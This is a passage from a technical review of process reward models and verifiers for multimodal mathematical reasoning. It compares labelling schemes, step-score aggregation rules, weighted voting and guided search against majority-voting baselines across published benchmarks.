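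Advantage is also more useful for guiding a search than for ranking finished solutions. If the advantages in a finished solution are exact, adding them up cancels the intermediate values: (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) = v₃ − v₁. The sum depends only on the first and last values, so it adds little to the ranking. During a search, advantage can distinguish an unfinished solution that is improving from one that merely had a good start.

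*AutoPSV* (2024) estimates these changes without continuations. It trains an outcome verifier to predict, from each partial solution, whether the final answer will be right. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction is the average outcome of all solutions that begin the same way, which is the value. A large enough relative drop in the prediction between two steps marks the first error. The labels are only as good as the outcome verifier, but they require much less compute than generating 16 continuations per step.

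### What to do after the first error

Training can include every step of a faulty solution or stop at the first error. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error to keep their comparison with outcome verifiers simple. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM more information than the location of the first mistake.

Wang and colleagues compared training on all steps with stopping at the first error. The Best-of-8 averages were 41.1 and 40.6 respectively, and the VisualProcessBench scores were 62.0 and 61.6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so this choice seems to matter far less than the choice between value and advantage.

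The small effect makes sense because once a solution contains a step the verifier recognises as wrong, its average score has already fallen, and labels on later steps add little information. Those labels are also harder to define, because a later step may not depend on the mistake. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* counts every step after an error as incorrect, but notes that this choice would not change a solution's score if the verifier were ideal. With a real verifier, it can have side effects. The URSA researchers found that their PRM tended to give late steps low scores, and attributed this to training solutions in which everything after the first error was unlikely to lead to the right answer.

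### Writing a check before the verdict

A discriminative verifier must judge a step in a single pass, without writing out intermediate work, even if the step contains a long calculation. A generative verifier can redo the calculation in writing.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a text-only verifier of this kind. In one example, a 1 × 1 × 1 cube is missing from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block, and the solution gives the surface area as still 40. ThinkPRM recalculates the area of the whole block and marks the first step correct. At the second step, it works out that removing the cube takes away three faces and exposes three new ones, and marks that step correct too.

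A written verdict alone can't rank two solutions that both pass. After the check, the program therefore adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes

score = P("yes") ÷ (P("yes") + P("no"))

ThinkPRM labels every step in its text but gives only one score for the whole or partial solution. Khalifa and colleagues found that these scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to separate good solutions from slightly better ones. Averaging several independent checks helps. In a guided search on MATH problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, using four checks per score instead of one raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM had labelled one step incorrect during a check, it was more likely to label later steps incorrect.

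### Training on filtered checks

To train ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned other models to reproduce their full text. Training the 14-billion-parameter version took an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

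Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 score on the olympiad problems in ProcessBench from 72.8 to 87.3. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 5.0 to 76.3. Much of that gain came from learning to finish its checks, since about half of them had ended without a usable verdict before training, often because the model got stuck in a loop or ran out of space.

The choice of filter matters too. Khalifa and colleagues also tried keeping every check whose verdict on the last step agreed with the final answer. This filter ignores the steps in between, so a check that approved a false step can pass. It gave them 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse at guiding a search.

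Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the looser filter for images in *MM-Verify*. They had GPT-4o check solutions step by step, on questions about geometry figures, charts, tables and rendered scenes, and kept the checks whose verdict agreed with the known answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these checks, had it write more, filtered those by the same rule and trained it again. The resulting model, MM-Verifier, checks a solution step by step but gives one verdict on the whole solution, so it is an outcome verifier rather than a PRM.

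The trained verifier's benefit varied with the policy model. When choosing among 12 solutions to each question in MathVista, a collection of mathematical questions about images, the verifier beat majority voting by 4.6 points for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, 1.2 points for Qwen2-VL and 0.4 points for a model Sun and colleagues had trained to write longer solutions. Training was still essential, since Qwen2-VL-72B, which is ten times larger than the verifier but lacked this training, did worse than majority voting in all three cases.

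### Training with reinforcement learning

Filtering requires good written checks to copy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only step labels because it rewards any check that leads to the right verdicts. Chen and colleagues combined the two methods in VRPRM, a multimodal PRM based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. It writes one short assessment of the entire solution, then outputs 0 or 1 for each step. The probability it assigns to 1 is the step's score. Because the assessment covers the entire solution, a step's score can depend on later steps, unlike in an ordinary PRM.

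Chen and colleagues began with 1,378 solutions from VisualPRM400K. They labelled steps with a success rate of at most 0.125 as incorrect and those with at least 0.75 as correct, and the rest had no effect on the loss. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, generated the reasoning, which they accepted only if its verdicts agreed with these labels. Because the reasoning is much longer than the labels, they gave each label token four times the weight of each reasoning token in the loss.

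The second stage used 40,000 solutions with labels but no written reasoning. VRPRM wrote 16 assessments of each solution, and each assessment earned a reward calculated mainly from its macro-F1 on the steps, with small bonuses for format and reasonable length. On the three-step triangle solution, an assessment with all three verdicts right would earn 1.0, one that missed only the misreading about 0.74, and one that approved every step about 0.41. Training then made VRPRM more likely to produce the assessments that scored above the average for that solution.

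VRPRM's macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench rose from 66.8 after the first training stage to 69.2 after the second. Continuing with supervised training on the same data pool instead lowered it to 61.2, and Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. But the supervised version trained on labels without written assessments, so it may have lost the ability to reason before judging. VRPRM was also given the reference answer in both training stages, but it does not have that answer at test time.

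### What the written check costs

Chen and colleagues measured speed and accuracy on VisualProcessBench using H200 GPUs:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Seconds per solution | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, before training | 42.5 | 5.5 | 854 |
| VRPRM | 69.2 | 2.1 | 242 |
| VRPRM without the written assessment | 65.5 | 0.55 | 35 |
| VisualPRM | 62.2 | 0.4 | 10 |

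VRPRM takes about five times as long as VisualPRM and scores 7 points higher. Without the written assessment, it is still 3.3 points ahead, so roughly half the lead must come from something else, such as its newer base model or its training. The assessment adds 3.7 points and makes scoring about four times slower.

ThinkPRM's checks are much longer, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens each, checking eight solutions would take 32,000 tokens, enough to generate more than 100 extra solutions of average length for a majority vote. For InternVL2.5-8B, though, those extra votes would improve the score only slightly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting averaged 38.8 with eight solutions and 40.9 with 128.

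## How are step scores used to choose or steer an answer?

A program can use a PRM's step scores to rank several solutions after the policy model has finished them. It can also use the scores earlier, to decide which unfinished solutions the policy model should continue.

### Combining step scores

To rank finished solutions, the program uses an *aggregation rule* to combine the scores p₁ to pₙ of a solution's n steps into one number. Suppose a PRM scores two four-step solutions, giving solution A 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and solution B 0.75 for every step.

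| Rule | Formula | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 0.775 | 0.75 | A |
| Minimum | smallest pᵢ | 0.4 | 0.75 | B |
| Maximum | largest pᵢ | 0.9 | 0.75 | A |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.292 | 0.316 | B |
| Sum of log-odds | Σ ln[pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)] | 6.19 | 4.39 | A |

A loses under the minimum because its last step is weak, but under the mean its three good steps make up for that. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The sum of log-odds gives very high scores extra weight, so raising a step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about as much as raising one from 0.5 to 0.92. Under this rule, A would have tied with the other solution even if its last step had scored only 0.1.

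Some rules also favour solutions of a certain length. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, so three steps at 0.8 (0.51) beat eight steps at 0.9 (0.43), although every step in the longer solution scored higher. Summing log-odds can favour long or short solutions, depending on the scores. A step above 0.5 adds to the total, so eight steps at 0.7 (6.8) beat four at 0.8 (5.5). A step below 0.5 subtracts from it, so the sum favours short solutions on problems where most scores are low. The minimum has a milder bias against length, since a long solution has more chances to contain a low score. The mean has no length bias, but a single error lowers it less in a long solution.

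VisualPRM reached an average accuracy of 41.1 when it chose among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B by the mean of their step scores. Wang and colleagues got 40.4 with the minimum and 35.9 with the maximum. The maximum did badly because most solutions had an early step that scored close to 1, whether or not a mistake followed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mean did best because it pools many judgements, though its lead over the minimum is small. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), a text-only study, found the same order but still used the minimum by default, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

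*MM-PRM* found almost the reverse. When its verifier chose among 16 solutions from its own policy model, on problems like those in training, ranking them by their maximum step score gave 43.4, the mean 43.0 and the minimum 37.4. The difference may come from training the verifier on soft labels. With these labels, a step should score close to 1 only when the solution is almost certain to reach a correct answer, which is rarely the case for an opening step on a hard problem.

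The same verifier also shows how badly a rule can fail. On competition problems from OlympiadBench, it chose among 16 solutions by the standard InternVL2.5-8B:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 5.2 |
| Mean | 15.3 |
| Maximum | 16.7 |
| Minimum | 2.7 |
| Product | 2.0 |
| Sum of log-odds | 1.3 |

Three of the rules did worse than picking at random, probably because they favour short solutions. Most step scores are probably below 0.5 on problems this hard, and in that case all three rules favour solutions with few steps, including replies that jump straight to an answer. The results on MathVision, another mathematics benchmark, showed the same pattern. With the project's own policy model, which had learned to write in clearly marked steps, no rule did worse than picking at random on either benchmark.

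Another option is to use only the last step's score. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that in text-only mathematics this worked poorly for verifiers trained on human step labels, but much better for those trained on automatic labels. This makes sense because a Monte Carlo label on the last step reflects the whole solution, whereas a human label judges only that step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports that the effect of the rule depends on the PRM. Anyone deploying a verifier should therefore test several rules on problems with known answers, using the policy model they intend to run.

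### Weighted voting

*Weighted voting* combines a verifier with self-consistency. The program adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose a policy model attempts the triangle problem, where the right answer is 24, six times:

- Three solutions answer 30 and score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, for a total of 1.05.
- Two solutions answer 24 and score 0.80 and 0.70, for a total of 1.50.
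- One solution forgets to halve the product, answers 48 and scores 0.85.

Majority voting picks 30, Best-of-N picks 48 and weighted voting picks 24. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so a single overrated solution is less likely to win, and a common mistake can lose if its solutions score low.

Overrated solutions become more of a problem as N grows. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) analyses a rule that rates each answer by its highest-scoring solution, which always picks the same answer as Best-of-N. The paper assumes each answer's scores follow a bell curve. Its bounds imply that, with enough samples, the rule almost always picks the right answer if that answer's scores have the widest spread. If a wrong answer's scores have a wider spread, the rule almost always fails, even if the right answer scores higher on average. The result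 is idealised, because real scores can't exceed 1, but it fits the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 samples.

In a weighted vote, an answer's total is the number of solutions that reach it multiplied by their average score. A wrong answer three times as common as the right one therefore beats it unless the wrong answer's solutions score, on average, less than a third as high. A verifier that gives almost everything a score between 0.8 and 1 can hardly change the result. The product rule helps by spreading the scores out. Eight steps at 0.95 give 0.66, while eight at 0.85 give 0.27. This may be why *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that the product worked well for weighted voting, while the minimum worked well for Best-of-N.

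### Guiding the next step

In *guided search*, the program uses the PRM while the policy model is still writing. In the simplest version, *greedy* search, the policy model generates N candidates for the next step, the PRM scores each one, and the program keeps the best. The policy model then continues from it. In the triangle problem, a good PRM would give "BC = 10" a low score, so the program could discard that step before the policy model multiplied by it.

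Greedy search can find solutions that the policy model would rarely write in a single attempt. Suppose a solution needs four steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A single attempt succeeds 6% of the time. At least one of eight attempts is correct 40% of the time, so Best-of-8 can't do better than that. Greedy search with eight candidates per step and a perfect verifier would succeed 98% of the time, for about the same amount of generated text.

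The advantage disappears quickly if the verifier makes mistakes. If it picks a correct step 80% of the time, the four-step solution succeeds 41% of the time and a ten-step solution 11%. The program can't undo a bad choice because it has already discarded the alternatives.

*Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions. With a beam width of 4 and an expansion size of 4, the policy model writes four continuations of each retained solution, and the verifier keeps the best four of the 16. A correct step that scores slightly too low can then stay in the search until later steps confirm it. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a further safeguard in LLaVA-CoT, which returns to an earlier stage when all the current candidates look poor.

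*Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested beam search with these settings on ten visual tasks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and also checked them, so the verifier was a prompted judge rather than a trained PRM. The score was the share of "correct" verdicts in five checks. When the model reasoned in text, beam search beat Best-of-5 on seven of the ten tasks. On a task about network flow, accuracy was 54.7% with beam search and 39.8% with Best-of-5. But on V* Bench, which asks about small details in large images, beam search scored 37.8%, below the 46.2% for a single unguided solution. Beam search also generated more text than Best-of-5, so some of its gains may come from the extra computation.

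Lin and colleagues then classified 100 errors from each search method, in a version of the experiment where the model could also run code to edit the image. Step-by-step search greatly reduced faulty intermediate steps. The remaining errors came mainly from the verifier, which caught blatant mistakes but missed subtle ones.

More searching can amplify a verifier's mistakes. A beam of four with twelve expansions each produces 48 candidates per step, or 480 over ten steps, and the program keeps those with the highest scores, including any that the verifier has overrated. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proposes treating each score as uncertain and allowing for plausible errors during the search. In text-only mathematics, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that guided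 search did not beat Best-of-N despite using more compute, and that greedy methods did significantly worse than Best-of-N.

### A beam that shrinks

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, start with a wide beam and narrow it as the solution grows. Their program treats every 30 tokens as a step, rather than looking for sentence or paragraph breaks. The beam size at step t is

bₜ = max(b₀ − kt, ε)

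By default, the initial size b₀ is 12, the beam shrinks by k = 1 at each step, and the minimum size ε is 2. The search then works like this:

1. The policy model writes the first 30 tokens of 12 solutions.
2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best 11.
3. The policy model adds one 30-token continuation to each, and the program keeps the best 10.
4. This continues until two partial solutions remain. The policy model finishes both, and the program returns the one with the higher score.

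A solution ten segments long requires 75 segments of text (12 + 11 + … + 3), 7.5 times as much as a single solution. In the experiments, this ratio ranged from 7.2 to 8.7, roughly the same as for Best-of-8.

Hu and colleagues chose this schedule because they thought early scores were unreliable. In a sample of 5,000 questions, success rates varied most after early steps, and the PRM's training loss was also highest there. But the PRM learns to predict a success rate, and even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.69 when the true rate is 0.5. The high early loss may therefore reflect uncertain outcomes rather than poor predictions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* found that its verifier became less reliable as solutions got longer, which would be a reason not to narrow the beam.

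The PRM, based on Qwen2-VL-7B, was trained to predict each candidate's success rate and also to rank candidates that continue the same partial solution, using pairs whose success rates differed by more than 0.3. The ranking objective suits search because the verifier has to choose between such candidates.

With this method, Qwen2-VL-7B's average on eight benchmarks rose from 51.2 to 59.6, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 59.6 to 64.2. The largest gain was on M3CoT, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, where Qwen2-VL-7B went from 57.8 to 72.3. Some of the PRM's training questions also came from M3CoT, so it had already been trained on similar questions.

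Most of the improvement seems to come from the PRM rather than the shrinking beam. On four of the benchmarks, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 53.8 on its own. With the same PRM and about the same compute, Best-of-8 raised this to 61.5, greedy search to 61.2 and the shrinking beam to 62.4. The shrinking beam averaged only 0.9 points more than Best-of-8, which ranks finished solutions, and it was slightly worse on MathVista.

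### Rewriting the faulty step

A generative verifier can also correct an error. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *GM-PRM*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to assess each step's purpose, its agreement with the image and its logic, and to rewrite the first step it judges wrong. They use it in a procedure called Refined Best-of-N. With N = 8, it works as follows:

1. The policy model writes four solutions, and GM-PRM checks each one until it finds an error.
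2. For each faulty solution, GM-PRM rewrites the wrong step. The policy model receives the correct steps before it and the rewritten step, and continues from there.
3. For each solution without a detected error, the policy model writes a new one from scratch.
4. GM-PRM checks the four new solutions. Among all eight, the program picks the one with the highest mean step score, considering only solutions with no detected error if there are any.

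In the triangle problem, GM-PRM might replace step 2 with "AC = 10 is the hypotenuse, so BC = 8", and the policy model could then reach 24. The correction matters most when the policy model misreads the figure in every attempt, because Best-of-N can't help in that case.

The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.9 to 5.9 points over a single solution across six policy models. On WeMath, one of the five, it beat self-consistency by 3.5 to 4.9 points for the three models tested.

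It is unclear how much of this comes from the rewriting. For three of the policy models, Zhang and colleagues measured pass@8, the highest accuracy that selecting among eight solutions could reach. Rewriting raised it by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, for example from 62.5% to 63.4% for MiniCPM-V2.6. Rewriting may also have increased the number of correct solutions per problem, which would make selection easier, but pass@8 doesn't measure that.

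Rewriting also lets the verifier contribute its own problem-solving ability, which makes gains for weaker policy models harder to interpret. MiniCPM-V2.6 improved from 28.1 to 34.0 with GM-PRM, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model GM-PRM was built from, scored 43.3 with a single solution, so using it alone would have worked better. The gains for InternVL3-38B (49.5 to 52.4) and InternVL3-78B (48.5 to 52.1) are more useful because those models were already stronger than the verifier's base model.

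### Scoring the whole solution at once

Ong and colleagues compared three ways of using the same PRMs. Greedy search picks the highest-scoring next step, and step averaging ranks finished solutions by their mean step score. One-shot search gives the PRM the entire solution as one long step and uses the probability of a single "+" as the solution's score. The PRM then works like an outcome reward model (ORM), although it was trained on labels for individual steps.

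The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks: two sets of visual puzzles, MathVista, and MMMU, which covers university subjects. In cells with two figures, the first is for the 3-billion-parameter PRM and the second is for the 7-billion-parameter one.

| Policy model | Single solution | Majority vote | Greedy search | Step averaging | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 53.5 | 51.3 / 51.7 | 52.7 / 51.0 | 54.2 / 54.6 |
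| Gemma3-12B | 47.7 | 53.2 | 51.9 / 52.1 | 52.2 / 52.7 | 54.5 / 55.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3 | 59.7 | 56.9 / 58.9 | 57.7 / 57.5 | 59.7 / 59.6 |

One-shot scoring beat step averaging in every case, usually by 2 to 3 points. Greedy search was the worst of the three methods in four of the six combinations, and on some benchmarks it did worse than no guidance. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 29.9% to about 28% on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and Gemma3-12B's from 57.7% to about 55% on MMMU.

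Majority voting beat both greedy search and step averaging in all six combinations. One-shot scoring beat majority voting by 0.7 to 2.7 points for the two smaller policy models and tied with it for Gemma3-27B.

Ong and colleagues suggest that greedy search propagates errors, because the step that looks best now may not lead to the best solution, and later steps build on it. This is consistent with how errors compound when a program can't go back to an earlier step.

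They attribute the success of one-shot scoring to context. A contradiction in step 3 or 4 might reveal that step 2 was wrong, but it comes too late to affect the score for step 2. A single score given at the end can be based on the whole solution, including the final answer. The last-step score would have the same advantage, so testing it alongside the one-shot score would have helped show whether context is the reason.

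Step averaging also gave high scores to some wrong solutions. Ong and colleagues suspect the cause is the imbalance between correct and incorrect steps in their training data. But VisualPRM's training data was even more unbalanced, and in their tests one-shot scoring had no consistent advantage for VisualPRM. One-shot scoring was 0.6 points better than step averaging with one policy model and about 1 point worse with three others.

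How the training data handled steps after an error may be a better explanation. Ong and colleagues removed those steps, so their PRMs never learned how to score them. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3 and the PRM gives 0.1 to that step but 0.95 to all the others, the mean is still 0.865. VisualPRM's training data included the later steps, usually labelled "incorrect", so it was more likely to score them low.

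These results suggest that a user who only wants the best of several finished solutions may not need separate step scores at test time. Step labels can still be worth collecting for training. With Best-of-8, Hu and colleagues' verifier averaged 59.8 when trained only on final outcomes and 61.5 when trained on steps as well. Wang and colleagues also found that their PRM beat an ORM trained on nearly the same data.

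Training on steps matters more when the verifier has to guide the policy model. In greedy search, the outcome-only version of Hu and colleagues' verifier averaged 55.1, only slightly above the 53.8 for a single solution, while the version trained on steps averaged 61.2. But the training may not need step labels. In text-only beam search, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a verifier trained to predict final outcomes from partial solutions remained competitive, while one trained on automatically generated step labels did substantially worse.

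Guided search may not be worth the trouble, even with a verifier that can score partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) tested guided search on exam questions in several languages, but got its best result from plain self-consistency.

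## How much do verifiers help on problems like those they were trained on?

Multimodal PRMs typically score two to three percentage points higher than majority voting over the same solutions when the problems are similar to those in their training data and the solutions come from policy models whose outputs they were trained on. Papers' headline gains are often two or three times as large because they measure improvement over a single solution.

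This section uses "familiar" loosely. Most of the tests are public benchmarks of school and university mathematics, and the training sets contain similar questions.

### Why majority voting is the fair baseline

Best-of-8 requires eight solutions. Taking the most common answer among them, known as majority voting, needs almost no extra computation, so the verifier should be judged by how much it improves on that. In tests by Wang and colleagues, VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's average from 32.8 to 41.2, but majority voting alone reached 38.8. About 6 of the 8.4 points therefore came from sampling several times, and 2.4 from the verifier.

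Pass@1 figures are also less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues took some of theirs from a public leaderboard, OpenCompass, whose prompts and settings may have differed from their own. Their average seems sound, because picking at random among their sampled solutions gave 33.0. But on individual benchmarks, published figures for the same model vary widely. InternVL2.5-8B scores 64.5 on MathVista according to Wang and colleagues, but 56.4 in *MM-PRM*, where the figure comes from picking at random among 16 sampled solutions. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed Athena, use 64.5 in one table and 58.3 in another. This eight-point spread is as large as many of the gains attributed to verifiers. Comparing a verifier with a majority vote avoids the problem, because both use the same solutions.

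### The lead over majority voting

Three projects report all the figures needed for a fair comparison. The averages below cover six benchmarks for the URSA verifier and seven for the other two.

| Verifier | Policy model | N | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URSA | URSA-8B | 4 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| URSA | URSA-8B | 32 | 54.7 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 |
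| VisualPRM | InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| VisualPRM | InternVL2.5-8B | 128 | 32.8 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 44.0 |
| Athena | InternVL2.5-8B | 8 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| Athena | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| Athena | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

The PRM outperforms majority voting by 2.0 to 3.2 points in every row. Majority voting alone achieves about half to three-quarters of the PRM's improvement over pass@1.

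A lead of two or three points can still save a lot of sampling. URSA-8B did about as well with four solutions and the verifier as with a vote among 32. InternVL2.5-8B did slightly better with eight solutions and VisualPRM than with a vote among 128. These verifiers can score a whole solution in one forward pass, so they use much less compute than generating the extra solutions would.

### URSA on its own policy model

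The URSA verifier is especially close to its policy model. It is a fine-tuned copy of URSA-8B, and most of its training solutions came from URSA-8B too. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* gives these results with 32 solutions per problem:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Majority vote | URSA verifier | Lead over vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 45.7 | 50.7 | 55.0 | 4.3 |
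| MathVista, geometry problems | 81.7 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 1.8 |
| MathVision | 28.7 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 2.0 |
| WeMath | 53.6 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 1.7 |
| DynaMath | 44.7 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 2.5 |
| GeoQA | 73.5 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 2.2 |

The verifier did better on all six, which is more convincing than any single lead. The geometry part of MathVista has only 208 questions, so a 1.8-point lead there is about four questions.

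The paper highlights a 16.6% relative improvement on MathVerse with four solutions, from 45.7 to 53.3. Majority voting among four solutions reached 49.3, so the verifier added 4.0 points over voting.

The verifier's lead also depended on both kinds of training data. When the URSA researchers removed the solutions with inserted misreadings, its score on the MathVista geometry problems fell from 87.2 to 83.2, below the majority vote. When they trained it only on those solutions, it scored 83.0. So being close to the policy model was not enough to make the verifier useful.

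These experiments don't show that step labels are better than outcome labels, because the outcome verifier was InternVL2.5-8B, a general-purpose model, and the paper doesn't mention training it to verify. It did about as well as majority voting.

### VisualPRM and the value of step labels

VisualPRM provides a better test of whether step labels help. Wang and colleagues trained an outcome verifier on nearly the same data, merging each solution's steps into one and replacing the step labels with a single label. The PRM led this verifier by 1.5 points when choosing among eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, and by 4.3 points when choosing among 128.

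The gap grew because the outcome verifier stopped benefiting from more samples. It averaged 39.7 with both 8 and 128 solutions, while the PRM rose steadily from 41.2 to 44.0. The outcome verifier seems to have overrated the extra wrong solutions more often than the PRM did. Athena shows a similar pattern on MathVista. With 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its PRM reached 82.4%, while its outcome verifier did about as well as majority voting.

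VisualPRM's lead over voting varied by benchmark. With 128 solutions, it was 7.3 points on MathVerse and 6.2 on WeMath, but only 1.1 on MMMU. On DynaMath, voting scored higher at every sample size, by 0.4 points with eight solutions and 3.2 with 128.

The scoring rule may explain the DynaMath result. The benchmark has 501 questions with ten variants each, and Wang and colleagues report worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers every variant correctly. A method that gets each variant right 90% of the time, independently, would solve only about 35% of the questions. This rule rewards consistency, and a vote is less likely than a verifier to pick an unusual answer. The URSA researchers averaged accuracy over all variants, and their verifier beat voting. But they also used a different verifier and policy model, so the scoring rule may not fully explain the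 difference.

Using VisualPRM to choose among eight solutions also improved larger InternVL2.5 models, raising the 26-billion-parameter model's average by 8.9 points over pass@1, the 38-billion model's by 6.3 and the 78-billion model's by 5.9. Wang and colleagues don't report majority voting for these three, so it is unclear how much the verifier added beyond voting. If voting provided the same share of the gain as it did for the 8-billion model, the verifier would have added around two points.

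### Athena and the cost of good labels

All three policy models in the Athena tests also contributed to the verifier's training data. The verifier, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, beat majority voting by 3.2 points with a policy model about ten times its size. This suggests that a verifier doesn't need to be as large as its policy model, at least when it was trained on that model's solutions.

Athena's 5,000 samples with step labels were not its only training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues first trained the model as an outcome verifier on about 600,000 questions with sampled solutions. Their results on MathVista with Qwen2.5-VL-7B show what each stage added:

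- Majority voting scored 71.6, and the outcome verifier 72.8.
- A PRM trained on the 5,000 filtered samples alone scored 74.1.
- Starting from the outcome verifier instead of the base model raised this to 74.8.
- Showing the model solutions with errors twice as often raised it to 75.2.

Replacing the 5,000 samples with 300,000 ordinary Monte Carlo samples gave 75.5, almost the same result. The filtering therefore saved a lot of computation but didn't make the final verifier more accurate. Even without the outcome training, a verifier trained on the 5,000 samples did better than the outcome verifier, which is good evidence that step labels help.

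It is harder to tell whether Athena is better than VisualPRM, because Wang, Liu and colleagues copied VisualPRM's published scores instead of running it on their own solutions. For InternVL2.5-8B, Athena's average of 39.2 is below VisualPRM's 41.2. But the majority vote was also lower in the Athena experiments, at 36.0 compared with 38.8, so Athena improved on its own baseline by more (3.2 points compared with 2.4). The sampling temperature, which controls how random the solutions are, is unlikely to explain the difference in baselines, because it was 0.8 for Athena and 0.7 for VisualPRM, and VisualPRM's average varied by only 0.6 points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. Different prompts or ways of extracting answers are more likely causes.

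Most of these policy models write fairly short solutions and rarely correct themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried labelling steps with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length. It recovered from mistakes so often that over 98% of steps got the label "correct". Monte Carlo labels from such a model contain almost no examples of errors, so the gains above may not carry over to verifiers trained on them.

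### MM-PRM on held-out problems

*MM-PRM* comes closest to testing a verifier on problems like those it was trained on. Its test questions come from the same collection as its training questions, and the same policy model wrote the solutions to both. When the verifier chose among 16 solutions per question, accuracy was about nine percentage points higher than the 33.9% for a single solution. Each solution's score was the average of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), of its steps.

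The pass@1 figure is reliable because it comes from the same solutions, but *MM-PRM* doesn't report a majority-voting score. If voting provided half to three-quarters of the gain, as it did in the other projects, the verifier added two to five points.

The result with only two solutions is more informative, because voting can't help when two different answers are tied. The verifier still reached 38.6%, so nearly all of that 4.7-point gain must come from scoring better solutions above worse ones. Accuracy rose further with more solutions but began to level off after eight.

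### What limits the gain

A PRM's scores contain errors even on problems like those it was trained on. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, trained a PRM on most of VisualPRM400K and tested it on held-out examples from the same sources. For one source, MathV360K, they compared the PRM's predicted success rates with the measured ones. The differences centred on zero, so the PRM did not overestimate or underestimate success on average, but individual predictions were too high in some cases and too low in others.

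Some of that scatter is measurement error. A success rate estimated from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The rest is the PRM's own error, and even a modest overestimate can cause a wrong solution to be selected.

### Verifiers without special training

General-purpose models are poor verifiers unless trained for the task. When Wang and colleagues prompted InternVL2.5-8B to judge its own eight solutions, its choices averaged 33.2, against 33.0 for random picks. The 78-billion-parameter version reached only 34.2. Both models gave most solutions similar scores, which left little basis for choosing among them.

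Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, also tested Best-of-N without a trained PRM. They scored solutions by the policy model's own confidence or by asking another model to judge them. On MathVista, voting beat Best-of-N for all three open models, but not for the two closed ones:

| Policy model | Chain of thought, one solution | Best-of-N | Majority vote |
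|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Mulberry-8B | 62.1 | 64.5 | 70.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0 | 66.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8 | 85.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 |

The percentages fit a sample of 211 questions, so Gemini's difference is only three questions, while the open models' leads are 9 to 15. Ahmadpour and colleagues conclude that external verification gives open models the most reliable gains. The MathVista results don't support this, although the researchers also tested two other benchmarks.

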